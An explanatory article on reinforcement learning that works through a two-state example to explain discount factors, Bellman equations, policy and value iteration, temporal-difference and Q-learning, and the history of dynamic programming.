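# Bellman equations, discounting and the reliability of far-future rewards

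## Rewards, policies and the sum an agent is trained to maximise

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the consequences of its own actions. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a robot simulator or a computer terminal, and receives a numerical reward after each action. Nobody shows it the correct action, so it has to work out from the rewards which behaviour brings in the most reward over time. Researchers have trained programs to play Atari games and Go this way, and they now use the same methods to turn language models into assistants and software agents.

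Much of the difficulty comes from delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that provides wireless coverage and is low on battery. Hovering above a dense cluster of users earns a high reward at every step until the battery dies, while flying off to recharge earns less now but may earn more overall. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed a way to handle delay in the 1950s. A Bellman equation writes the long-term value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. The discounting is done by multiplying that next value by a number from 0 to 1, called the discount factor or γ (gamma), which largely determines how much distant consequences affect what an agent learns to do.

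### States, actions and a two-state example

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action) and a reward for each step. In chess, the state is the position on the board and the actions are the legal moves.

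"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Whether this holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. Suppose a robot's state is a single camera image. Two identical images can be taken at different speeds, so the same action can lead to different places. Adding the speed to the state fixes this.

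An MDP with two states is enough to show most of what discounting does.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | rest | 1 | A |
| A | invest | 0 | B |
| B | (no choice) | 2 | B with probability 0.9, A with probability 0.1 |

In state A, the agent can collect a small steady income, or it can give up one step's income to set up a source that yields twice as much per step. At every step, that source has a one-in-ten chance of failing, which returns the agent to A.

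A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. B offers no choice, so a policy here only has to specify what the agent does in A. The agent could always rest, always invest, or, for example, invest 30% of the time.

An episode is one run of interaction from a starting state to an end, such as a single game of chess. The two-state example has no natural end, but many real tasks do, including most of those people now give language models. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model working in a computer terminal as an MDP. The state is the whole history so far: the instructions, the model's past commands and what the terminal printed in reply. An action is the next command. The episode ends when the model submits its work, runs out of time or fills up its context. A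 checking program then typically gives a reward of 1 or 0, and all earlier steps receive no reward.

The modeller chooses what counts as a step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, so a single terminal command may take dozens of steps. Because γ applies at every step, the same γ discounts a reward several commands away much more heavily when each token is a step than when each command is.

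### The return, and why it needs a discount or an end

The quantity an agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onward, each multiplied by its discount weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The return weights a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Over three steps of the example, starting in A, resting brings rewards of 1, 1, 1 and investing brings 0, 2, 2 if the better income doesn't collapse. With γ = 0.5, the returns are 1.75 for resting and 1.5 for investing. With γ = 0.9, they are 2.71 and 3.42, so investing becomes the better choice even though the rewards haven't changed.

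One reason to discount rewards is that endless undiscounted sums often can't rank policies. An agent that always rests collects 1 on every step. An agent that always invests collects, on average, 0 on the first step, then 2, then 1.8, then 1.82, and stays close to 1.82 after that. Investing clearly gives the better income, but both totals are infinite, so comparing them can't show which policy is better.

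An end point fixes this, since a finite number of finite rewards has a finite sum. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on training language models, accordingly uses γ = 1 for text generation, where every response stops at an end marker or a maximum length. A discount factor below 1 fixes it too. Suppose no reward is larger than R. Then the return is at most

R + γR + γ²R + … = R(1 + γ + γ² + …).

Call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying S by γ shifts every term one place along and loses only the leading 1, so γS = S − 1, which gives S = 1/(1−γ). The return is therefore at most R/(1−γ). In the two-state example R is 2, so no policy can earn a return above 20 at γ = 0.9, or above 200 at γ = 0.99. (The factor 1/(1−γ) also goes by the name of effective horizon, the number of steps over which a discounted agent in effect adds up reward.)

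A third option is to maximise the average reward per step instead of the sum. Bista lists this as a separate type of problem. In the example, investing would rank above resting on this average, 1.82 to 1, but the average would not count the step that the agent gives up at the start.

*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes the usual convention of setting γ below 1 for endless tasks or to stabilise training, and to 1 otherwise. But a discount also changes behaviour when the sum of rewards would be finite without it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an undiscounted agent whose only reward comes at a goal has no reason to hurry, since it receives the same return whether it arrives on step 10 or step 500. With a discount, each extra step reduces its return.

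### Values

Because transitions can be random, an agent can't predict its return exactly and can only work with an expectation. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

Suppose the policy in the example is "always rest" and γ = 0.9. Then V(A) is 1/(1−0.9) = 10. Now let the agent invest once and go back to resting whenever it next finds itself in A. It gets nothing on the first step. On step t after that, it is still in B with probability 0.9 to the power t−1. It receives 2 if so and 1 if not, which averages to 1 plus that probability. Weighting these averages by γᵗ and adding them up gives Q(A, invest) ≈ 13.7. That beats 10, so "always rest" can't be the best policy at this discount factor. (A Bellman equation gets the same number without summing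 an infinite series.)

Bhandari and colleagues note that when the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end and γ = 1, the Q-value of an action is the probability of solving the task after taking it.

An optimal policy has the highest attainable value in every state at once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that such a policy always exists for an MDP with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, and that it need not involve any randomness. However, the policy is optimal with respect to the chosen γ. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, observes that when the same algorithm is run with two different discount factors, it isn't clear which resulting policy is "better".

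### The objective, the discount in the algorithm and the length of an episode

Comparing policies requires an objective, which defines good behaviour. The objective need not include the discount factor γ that the algorithm uses. For example, a designer who wants a high score in a video game cares about the total, so points in the fifth minute count as much as points in the first. The algorithm may discount later points only because this helps it learn.

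*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) describes two readings of the discount factor γ. If γ belongs to the environment, the designer wants the agent to maximise the discounted sum. If it belongs to the learning agent, the designer wants the total reward and uses discounting only to help training. The survey calls the two views mostly equivalent for optimisation, but says the difference may matter for value alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what people actually want. That seems right, and if anything understated, because an agent that neglects the distant future is doing what the designer wants on the first reading but making a mistake by the designer's own standard on the second.

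van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far apart the two can drift. Their objective was the undiscounted reward over 12 steps in small grid worlds, and they compared the best possible policy with the policy that is optimal for a discounted, endless sum. In one grid the agent had to accept a small penalty on the way to a large reward, and high discount factors did best. In another, a high discount factor sent the agent to a large reward first and left it too few steps to fetch a small one. A low discount factor sent it to the small reward first, and it had time for both. In a third grid, wind sometimes blew the agent off course towards a penalty. There the best action depended on how much time was left, and no discount factor closed the gap completely, because a discounted agent can follow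 one fixed rule regardless of the clock.

Agents are commonly trained on discounted rewards but evaluated on the undiscounted total. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) gives 0.99 as the most common discount factor in many simulated-robot tasks. Episodes in these tasks often last 1,000 steps, and 0.99 to the power 1,000 is about 0.00004. A reward at the end of the episode therefore counts in full towards the undiscounted total but has almost no weight in the learner's calculation at the start. Castro suggests that papers report two discount factors, one for training and one for evaluation.

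The length of the training episode is also a separate choice. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish time limits that are part of the task from those that only make training convenient, for instance by restarting the agent often so that it sees more varied situations.

If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In the two-state example with a fixed limit and no discount, an agent in A should rest when one step is left, because investing earns no reward before the end. With two steps left the choices tie, and with three or more it should invest. A policy that depends only on the state can't switch between these choices as time runs out. Pardo and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulated one-legged robot whose reward grew with the distance it covered. When they gave the agent the remaining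 time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end.

If the time limit is only a convenience, the learner has to treat the cut-off as an interruption. Pardo and colleagues did this by adding the estimated value of the last state at the cut-off, where a naive implementation adds zero. Updating one value estimate with another is called bootstrapping. Their hopping robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same rule as standard practice for a large class of algorithms, which include future value after a time-out but not after a true ending. Short training episodes therefore don't by themselves produce a short-sighted agent, because the result also depends on what the algorithm does at the cut-off.

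### Three ways a distant reward can be unreliable

A far-off reward may never arrive. In the example, every payment in B after the first depends on the better income continuing, and the chance that it lasts 30 steps is about 4%. The risk can also come from the agent's own choices. Pardo and colleagues built a driving task in which the only reward is at an exit nine places ahead. Overtaking gets the car there faster, but each attempt carries a 10% risk of a crash that ends the episode without a reward.

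Even when a reward arrives, the agent may have misjudged its value. A learner can't see the 0.1 probability of collapse in the table, only what happens when it visits B. In about 35% of visits the income survives its first ten steps, and an agent that had watched only one such stretch could easily take B to be permanent. At γ = 0.9 it would then value B at 20, when the true figure (if it rests after each collapse) is about 15.3. The error comes from having too little experience of B to know how long the income lasts, not from a fault in the reward or the agent's objective.

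Finally, the reward may arrive exactly as the agent predicted and still measure the wrong thing. As Bista stresses, a badly chosen reward function can make undesirable behaviour optimal. Suppose the 2 in state B is a reading from a faulty sensor, and the agent's designer gains only 0.5 per step there. The reward is then a proxy, an approximation of what the designer wants. An agent that always invests records about 1.82 per step in the long run, while the designer gets about 0.45, less than half of what resting would have earned. More data about B won't help, because the agent's estimate of the recorded reward is already correct.

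## How Bellman equations split value into reward now and value later

In the two-state example, calculating the value of investing once required summing an infinite series, with a probability and a discount weight for every future step. A Bellman equation gives the same value, 13.7, in two lines of algebra. This works because the return from this step onward includes the return from the next step onward.

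### The equation for a fixed policy

Write rₜ for the reward on step t and Gₜ for the return from step t onward. Taking γ out of every term after the first gives

Gₜ = rₜ + γ(rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …) = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁.

This is arithmetic and holds for any sequence of rewards. We get from returns to values by taking the expectation of both sides for an agent in state s at step t that follows a fixed policy. The left side becomes V(s) by definition. On the right, the expected value of Gₜ₊₁ is harder to handle because it depends on which state the agent reaches next.

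The law of total expectation breaks that part up. An overall average equals the average within each case times the probability of that case, added up over the cases. Taking the possible next states s′ as the cases,

E[Gₜ₊₁ | sₜ = s] = Σ P(s′ | s) × E[Gₜ₊₁ | sₜ = s, sₜ₊₁ = s′],

where the sum runs over all next states and P(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy. Now the Markov property comes in. Once the agent is in s′, it makes no difference that it came from s, so the expectation on the right is simply V(s′). With r(s) for the expected immediate reward in s, the result is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

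V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′).

Splitting the return doesn't require the Markov property. QuantEcon, a project that publishes open lectures on computational economics, derives the same recursion for a firm's stream of profits using only the expectation rule. But the value in that derivation may depend on everything known at time t. The Markov property reduces this to one number per state.

For the policy "always rest" at γ = 0.9, the equations are

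V(A) = 1 + 0.9V(A)
V(B) = 2 + 0.9(0.9V(B) + 0.1V(A)).

The first equation gives V(A) = 10. Substituting that into the second gives 0.19V(B) = 2.9, so V(B) ≈ 15.26. Investing once and resting afterwards earns nothing now and leads to B, so Q(A, invest) = 0.9 × 15.26 ≈ 13.74.

For "always invest", the equation for B stays the same and the one for A becomes V(A) = 0.9V(B). Substituting gives 0.109V(B) = 2, so V(B) ≈ 18.35 and V(A) ≈ 16.51.

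An MDP with a thousand states gives a thousand linear equations in a thousand unknowns. *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, notes that these equations have exactly one solution if γ is below 1 or the policy is certain to reach an end from every state. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) writes them all at once as V = r + γPV, where V and r are lists with one number per state and P is the table of transition probabilities. The solution is V = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix.

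Each entry of that inverse matrix is the discounted number of steps that the agent can expect to spend in a particular state, given where it starts. The value of a starting state is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the reward per step in the corresponding state. For an always-investing agent that starts in A, the entries are about 1.74 for A and 8.26 for B, which add up to the effective horizon of 10. The agent earns 0 per step in A and 2 per step in B, so its value is 2 × 8.26, or about 16.5.

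### The best action and the principle of optimality

An agent that wants the best policy can put a maximum where the fixed policy's action stood. Writing V* and Q* for the highest attainable values, the Bellman optimality equations are

V*(s) = maxₐ ( r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) )

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′).

Both describe the same optimal behaviour, with the maximum in different places. In the equation for V*, the agent averages over next states for each action and then picks the best average, so it has to know the transition probabilities. In the equation for Q*, the maximum sits inside the average, and the agent picks its best next action after seeing which state it has reached. (This is why learning without a model of the environment usually works with Q.)

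In the example, the equation for A is V*(A) = max(1 + 0.9V*(A), 0.9V*(B)). The values of "always invest", V(A) = 16.51 and V(B) = 18.35, satisfy it. Resting once is worth 15.86 and investing is worth 16.51, so the maximum is the value of investing, which is what the policy already does.

The Bellman equation can use V* on its right-hand side, as if the agent had already solved the rest of the problem, because of what *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) calls the principle of optimality. If an agent follows an optimal policy, its remaining decisions must be optimal from its current state, however it got there. Otherwise, it could replace them with better ones and raise the total, which would mean the original policy wasn't optimal.

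The principle saves an agent from having to compare every possible sequence of actions. Twenty decisions between two actions make 1,048,576 sequences. When outcomes are random, even a full list of sequences isn't enough, because the right fifth action depends on what happened after the fourth. Bellman thought that listing whole sequences came from "a demand for too much information". An agent only needs to know what to do now, given its current state, and it can work that out from the values of the states it might reach next.

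When a colleague at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, objected that the principle wasn't rigorous, Bellman answered, "Of course not. It's not even precise." The exchange comes from his autobiography, which *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (Dreyfus, 2002) excerpts. The contraction proof below provides that rigour for an MDP with γ below 1.

### Policy iteration and value iteration

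The maximum makes the optimality equations nonlinear, so inverting one matrix no longer solves them. Two classic methods get round this.

Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. If the starting policy is "always rest", the values are 10 and 15.26. Resting in A is then worth 10 and investing is worth 13.74, so the improved policy invests in A. Evaluating this new policy gives values of 16.51 and 18.35. Resting in A would now be worth 15.86 and investing 16.51, so the policy stays the same. The values therefore satisfy the optimality equation, and the method stops.

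The value of 13.74 is for investing once, while the new policy invests every time. To see that the new policy is also an improvement, suppose the agent invests on the first k occasions when it has to choose in A and rests after that. For k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the value of A is 10, 13.74, 15.33 and 16.01, and it rises towards 16.51 as k grows. If deviating once from the old policy increases the value, each further deviation at the next opportunity increases it again. *Dynamic Programming* proves the general version, the policy improvement theorem, by unrolling the Bellman equation step by step in the same way. Since a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies and each switch is a strict improvement, policy iteration has to end.

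Policy iteration often ends quickly in practice. In the chapter's example, a manager runs two car rental locations with up to 20 cars each, which gives 441 possible states. He earns $10 per rental and can move up to five cars between the locations each night at $2 a car. With γ = 0.9, policy iteration started from the policy of never moving any cars and found the optimal policy after four improvements.

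Value iteration skips the full evaluation. It starts with a guess for every value, puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the optimality equation, and takes the results as the next guesses. Starting from zero in the two-state example gives:

| Sweep | Worth of resting in A | Worth of investing in A | New V(A) | New V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.90 | 3.71 |
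| 3 | 2.71 | 3.34 | 3.34 | 5.18 |
| 4 | 4.01 | 4.66 | 4.66 | 6.49 |
| Limit | 15.86 | 16.51 | 16.51 | 18.35 |

Investing becomes the better choice on the third sweep. When the initial guess is zero, the values after n sweeps are exactly the best discounted returns an agent can get with n steps left. Bellman built up his equations in this way.

On that third sweep, V(A) is still about 13 too low, but the choice is already right and stays right. The choice depends only on the difference between V(B) and V(A), and investing is better when that difference is above 1/0.9, or about 1.11. After the third sweep it is 1.84, compared with 1.83 in the limit. The overall level of the values takes far longer to settle, but it affects both actions equally, so it doesn't change the choice. I wouldn't count on this in general, because here the better income starts right after the agent invests. In a task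 where two actions only differ hundreds of steps later, the difference takes hundreds of sweeps to appear.

### Why there is exactly one answer

TV denotes the result of applying one sweep of value iteration to a set of values V. The operation T, called the Bellman operator, has two useful properties. If V is at least as high as U in every state, then TV is at least as high as TU, because raising the value of a possible next state can never lower an action's estimated value. And adding the same constant c to every value raises every result by γc, because the agent always lands in some state and γ multiplies that state's value.

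Now take any two sets of values, U and V, and let d be the largest gap between them in any state. Then in every state

V ≤ U + d, so TV ≤ T(U + d) = TU + γd.

Swapping U and V gives TU ≤ TV + γd. The largest gap between TU and TV is therefore at most γd, which makes T a contraction with factor γ. MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) gives this proof in economics lecture notes, using two conditions that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1965. The proof also covers a fixed policy, where each state has only one available action.

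It follows that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution. A solution exists because each sweep changes the values by at most γ times as much as the previous sweep did, so the values converge. There can't be two solutions, because a sweep leaves solutions unchanged, so the gap d between them would have to satisfy d ≤ γd, which forces d = 0. After n sweeps, the remaining error is at most γⁿ times the initial error, whatever the starting guess.

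Convergence slows down as γ approaches 1. In the two-state example, value iteration from zero needs 72 sweeps to bring both values within 0.01 of the truth at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it needs about 980. It is also easy to stop too early. A program can't see its true error, so it typically stops once a sweep changes the values very little. The contraction only guarantees that the remaining error is at most γ/(1−γ) times the last change. At γ = 0.99, a last change of 0.01 can leave an error of 0.99. (Errors in learned values grow in a similar way.)

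At γ = 1, a Bellman equation is no longer guaranteed to have exactly one solution. The equation for always resting becomes V(A) = 1 + V(A), which has no solution. If the reward for resting were 0, the equation would become V(A) = V(A), which any number satisfies.

A form of the split does survive without a discount. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied the best total over N steps as N grows, and showed that under certain conditions it grows like N times a constant g, the best average reward per step. The equation that replaces the discounted one is

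g + h(s) = maxₐ ( r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ),

where h(s) measures how much better or worse it is to start in s. In the two-state example g is about 1.82, the long-run average from investing, and h is about 1.82 higher in B than in A. An agent that starts in B is ahead by that amount for good.

### Learning the same values from experience

So far the agent has known every probability and reward. A learner that knows only what happens to it can't average over next states, but it can treat the state that it actually reaches as a sample. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this by moving V(s) a little towards the reward plus the discounted value of that next state:

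V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s)).

The step size α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent always rests in A and correctly values A at 10, but wrongly believes that the income in B is permanent, so V(B) = 20. Each time the income continues for another step, the target is 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 and V(B) does not change. When the income collapses, the target is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. With α = 0.1, V(B) drops from 20 to 19.1.

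Over many visits, V(B) falls towards 15.26. At that value, a step without a collapse raises the estimate slightly, since its target is 15.74, and a collapse lowers it towards 11. A step without a collapse is nine times as likely but changes the estimate by about one-ninth as much, so the two effects cancel on average. The Bellman equation holds for the average of the targets but almost never for a single target. With a constant step size, the estimate therefore keeps fluctuating around the correct value, and α has to shrink over time for it to settle.

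Q-learning applies the same idea to the optimality equation for Q:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)).

Because of the maximum, the agent can learn about a policy that it isn't following. Even if it rested 90% of the time in A and invested only to explore, its estimates would still move towards the values of always investing. With a separate table entry for every state and action, the estimates converge to Q* if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks α at a suitable rate. Bista lists as a common pitfall of the field the assumption that this convergence guarantee carries over to neural networks.

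Both methods bootstrap after a single step, so a distant reward takes many runs to affect the values of early positions. For example, if an agent starts with all values at zero in a corridor of 12 steps with a reward only at the end, the first run of one-step TD learning changes only the value of the last position. The value of the position before that first changes on the second run, and the value of the starting position first changes on the twelfth.

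An n-step return delays the bootstrap by adding up n observed rewards first:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ).

With n = 4, the reward first affects the value estimate for the start of the corridor on the third run, since only two bootstraps are needed to carry it there. A larger n also reduces the weight of the estimate at the end of the formula. At γ = 0.9, that weight is 0.9 when n = 1 and about 0.35 when n = 10. If n covers the whole episode, the formula no longer includes an estimate, and the agent learns from complete observed returns, which is called Monte Carlo learning.

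Longer returns are noisier because a sum of ten random rewards varies more than one reward does, so the agent needs more experience to average out the noise. The observed rewards also depend on what the agent did along the way. If a Q-learner explores by resting in the middle of a ten-step stretch, resting lowers the sum, and the algorithm underestimates the value of always investing unless it corrects for that detour.

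### From Shapley's games to Q-learning

The recursion appeared in game theory in 1953, in a paper by Lloyd Shapley. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit that paper with the first general dynamic model of a game. In Shapley's model, two players move at the same time, and their moves determine a payment from one to the other and the chance of each next state. Shapley gave every step some chance of ending the game instead of using a discount factor. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, restates the proof in modern notation. It uses the same contraction argument. If the game has at least a 10% chance of ending at each step, one round of the recursion shrinks any gap between two sets of values to at most 90% of its size.

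Bellman came to the subject from planning, after a colleague at RAND suggested in the summer of 1949 that he work on decisions in several stages. In an account that Dreyfus reproduces, Bellman says he chose the name "dynamic programming" partly to hide the mathematics from a Secretary of Defense who hated the word "research".

One of Bellman's early problems involved two gold mines and a delicate machine. Each day the owner sends the machine to one mine, where it either extracts a fixed share of the remaining gold or breaks for good. For each mine, Bellman multiplied the chance that the machine survives by the sum of today's gold and the value of continuing, and took the larger result. The solution is a simple rule that sends the machine to the mine where the expected gold today is largest relative to the chance of losing the machine. He was struck that the answer was easier to state as a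 rule for action than as a formula for the value. He warned that the rule fails in more complicated versions.

Ronald Howard developed policy iteration, which he published in a 1960 book, from his work on a mail-order problem. Howard (2002) recalls modelling the customers of the retailer Sears, Roebuck with about 50 states to decide who should get a catalogue. The best policy gave up some immediate profit to move customers into better states, and the predicted gain was several million dollars a year. His team found this policy by value iteration on vacuum-tube computers, which was so slow that he looked for a direct way to find it. Bellman had already described "approximation in policy space" in 1954, but Howard says he didn't know about this at the time.

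In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) wrote the problem almost exactly as textbooks do now, with an immediate income, a random transition and a discount factor below 1. He credited Howard with solving it, and treated the harder undiscounted case by letting the discount factor approach 1.

All of this work assumed a known model. In a 1988 paper on temporal differences, Richard Sutton analysed how a system can learn to predict by comparing its successive predictions, and Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis. Their work made it possible to use Bellman's equations on problems with unknown transition probabilities.

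### What one number per state leaves out

An agent that acts on a value function looks only one step ahead. It compares r + γV(s′) across its actions, so V(s′) is its only source of information about later rewards. Very different futures can have the same value. At γ = 0.9, a value of 10 could mean a reward of 1 on every step forever, a single reward of about 28.7 ten steps from now, or a one-in-ten chance of a reward of 100 right away. The agent is indifferent between them, and someone inspecting its value estimates can't tell which one it expects.

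Distributional methods, which Bista covers among the improvements on early deep reinforcement learning, learn the spread of possible returns as well as the average. That would distinguish the gamble from the other two futures, but not the steady income from the late payment, since both give a return of exactly 10.

A more basic failure occurs when s′ doesn't contain everything that matters for the future. Suppose the income in B always lasts exactly ten steps, but the agent can't see how many have passed. One in ten of its steps in B still ends in a collapse, so the observed frequencies match the original example, and one-step TD learning for a policy of resting in A still settles around 15.26. The true value is about 16.5 on the first step in B and 11 on the last. The average over the ten steps is 14.14, which the agent would learn from complete observed returns. The two methods would agree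 in the long run in a true MDP, but they differ here because the Bellman equation uses the same value for the next step in B however close the income is to ending.

Adding the missing information to the state fixes this but increases the number of states. With the age included, B becomes ten states and the equation is exact again. Bellman did the same in the problem behind his 1957 paper, which was deciding when to inspect and repair a machine. The state recorded how many items the machine had produced since the last check of each part that could fail.

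Rewards can also depend on the past. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 5 the first time it invests. Being in A is then worth about 21.5 before the agent has received the bonus and 16.5 afterwards, so no single V(A) is correct in both cases. Adding one bit to the state to record whether the agent has invested before fixes the problem.

Sometimes the recursion holds without any extra state. *On Continuous Dynamic Programming* considers rewards that are multiplied by a factor for every earlier transition, and notes that this model isn't Markovian in the usual sense, since each reward depends on the whole history. But each factor multiplies all later rewards, so it can be factored out in the same way as γ. This gives a Bellman equation whose discount varies from one transition to the next.

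The most general fix is to use the entire history as the state, as in the MDP for a language model working in a terminal. The state then includes everything the agent has observed. But the agent will almost never see the same state twice, so it has to estimate a state's value from other histories that look similar instead of learning it through repeated visits.

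## Which consequences count at a given discount factor

Discounting multiplies a reward by γ once for every step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a reward 100 steps away has to be about 38,000 times as large as an immediate one to count equally. At γ = 0.99, it only has to be 2.7 times as large.

### Effective horizon and half-life

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. A discounted reward of 1 on every step forever is worth the same as an undiscounted reward of 1 on each of the first 1/(1−γ) steps. This is why people say that an agent with γ = 0.99 looks 100 steps ahead.

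The weights keep shrinking by the same factor after step 100. From step T onward, they add up to γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + … = γᵀ/(1−γ). Dividing this by the total weight, 1/(1−γ), gives γᵀ as the share of weight beyond the first T steps. If T is the effective horizon, this share is about 37% for any γ close to 1.

The half-life is the number of steps H after which a reward's weight has halved. Solving γᴴ = 1/2 gives H = ln 2/(−ln γ). The share of the total weight beyond step H is also γᴴ, so half of the total weight lies beyond the half-life. For γ close to 1, −ln γ is close to 1−γ, so the half-life is about 0.69 times the effective horizon.

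| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Share beyond 10 steps | Share beyond 100 steps | Share beyond 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The terms vary between authors. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) uses "effective horizon" for the half-life and "quasi-horizon" for 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.95 these are 13.5 and 20 steps, which fits Hutter's remark that such an agent won't plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

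Both measures describe only the weights, not when the rewards arrive. If a task gives its only reward at step 300, that reward is weighted by γ³⁰⁰, which is 0.05 at γ = 0.99 and 0.74 at γ = 0.999. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained agents to adjust the settings of a search algorithm while it ran. With γ = 0.99, their performance fell as episodes grew longer than the 100-step horizon. The paper conjectures that the agents almost ignored rewards past that point. That seems plausible, but larger problems also have longer episodes and are harder for other reasons, so the correlation alone doesn't establish the cause.

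### Steps and seconds

γ acts once per decision, however long a decision takes. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions per second with γ = 0.99, so that its horizon of 100 steps lasts ten seconds. If an engineer speeds the controller up to 100 decisions per second and leaves γ alone, the horizon shrinks to one second. The weight of a reward five seconds away drops from 0.61 to 0.007. Nobody has touched the reward function, but the robot now has a reason to neglect consequences that used to matter to it.

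To keep the discount per second the same, the engineer has to raise γ to the power of the new step length divided by the old one. Here that gives 0.99^0.1, or about 0.999. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) scaled γ this way to prevent what it calls "unfair shortsightedness" at fine time steps.

*Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a paper on controlling a type of engine, sets 1/(1−γ) equal to the horizon in physical time divided by the step length. With a horizon of 100 time units, a decision every 10 units gives γ = 0.9, and a decision every unit gives γ = 0.99. The power rule gives nearly the same value for the shorter step, 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.9895.

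Rescaling γ preserves the agent's preferences, but learning still isn't equally easy at every step length. With shorter steps, more actions come between a cause and its effect, and the learner has to work out which of them mattered. In the robot experiments of *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization* (2023), scaling γ by the power rule made performance more sensitive to step length, and tuning γ separately for each step length could improve performance.

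### When a different γ changes the choice

In the two-state example, solving the Bellman equations with γ left as a symbol gives the value of A under each policy:

always rest: 1/(1−γ)

always invest: 2γ/((1−γ)(1+0.1γ))

Investing is better when 2γ > 1 + 0.1γ, or γ > 10/19 (about 0.526). The effective horizon at that threshold is only 2.1 steps, which is enough because the better income starts on the next step. The risk of collapse hardly affects the choice, since the threshold would still be 0.5 if the income in B were permanent.

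The best action can switch more than once as γ increases, so there isn't always a single such threshold between short-sighted and far-sighted behaviour. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a small counterexample called the hazard fork. Going left gives an immediate reward of 10. Going right gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in turn, so its return is 50γ − 50γ². This is above 10 only for γ between about 0.276 and 0.724.

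- At γ = 0.1, the right branch is worth 4.5, because the agent barely values the 50.
- At γ = 0.5, it is worth 12.5, because the 50 counts for twice as much as the loss that follows it.
- At γ = 0.9, it is worth 4.5 again, because the loss now cancels most of the gain.

The agents with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 both go left, so an observer couldn't tell from this choice which one gives more weight to future rewards. The agent with the intermediate γ chooses differently because it gives enough weight to the prize but too little to the loss that follows. Raising γ a little can therefore make an agent's choice worse, measured by total reward, and raising it further can make the choice better again.

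In a second fork by Samiei and colleagues, the left branch again pays 10, while the right branch pays 200 four steps later. This choice switches only once, when 200γ⁴ = 10. (The paper gives the switching point as 0.5, but the exact solution is about 0.473.)

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, show that the better of two policies can change any number of times as the discount factor γ varies. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The other leads through a chain of states with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, so its return is the polynomial r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …. A designer can choose the rewards so that this polynomial crosses 1 at any given list of discount factors. In a finite MDP, however, the number of switches is always finite. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that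 the discount factors from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many segments, with a single policy optimal throughout each.

Samiei and colleagues also compared values of γ for learning in grid worlds, judging them by the reward collected. The best effective horizon was about 16 steps when 40 small rewards lay in two tight clusters, and about 32 steps when the rewards were more spread out. It was 128 steps in a third environment, which had eight small rewards and one large prize that disappeared after a time limit.

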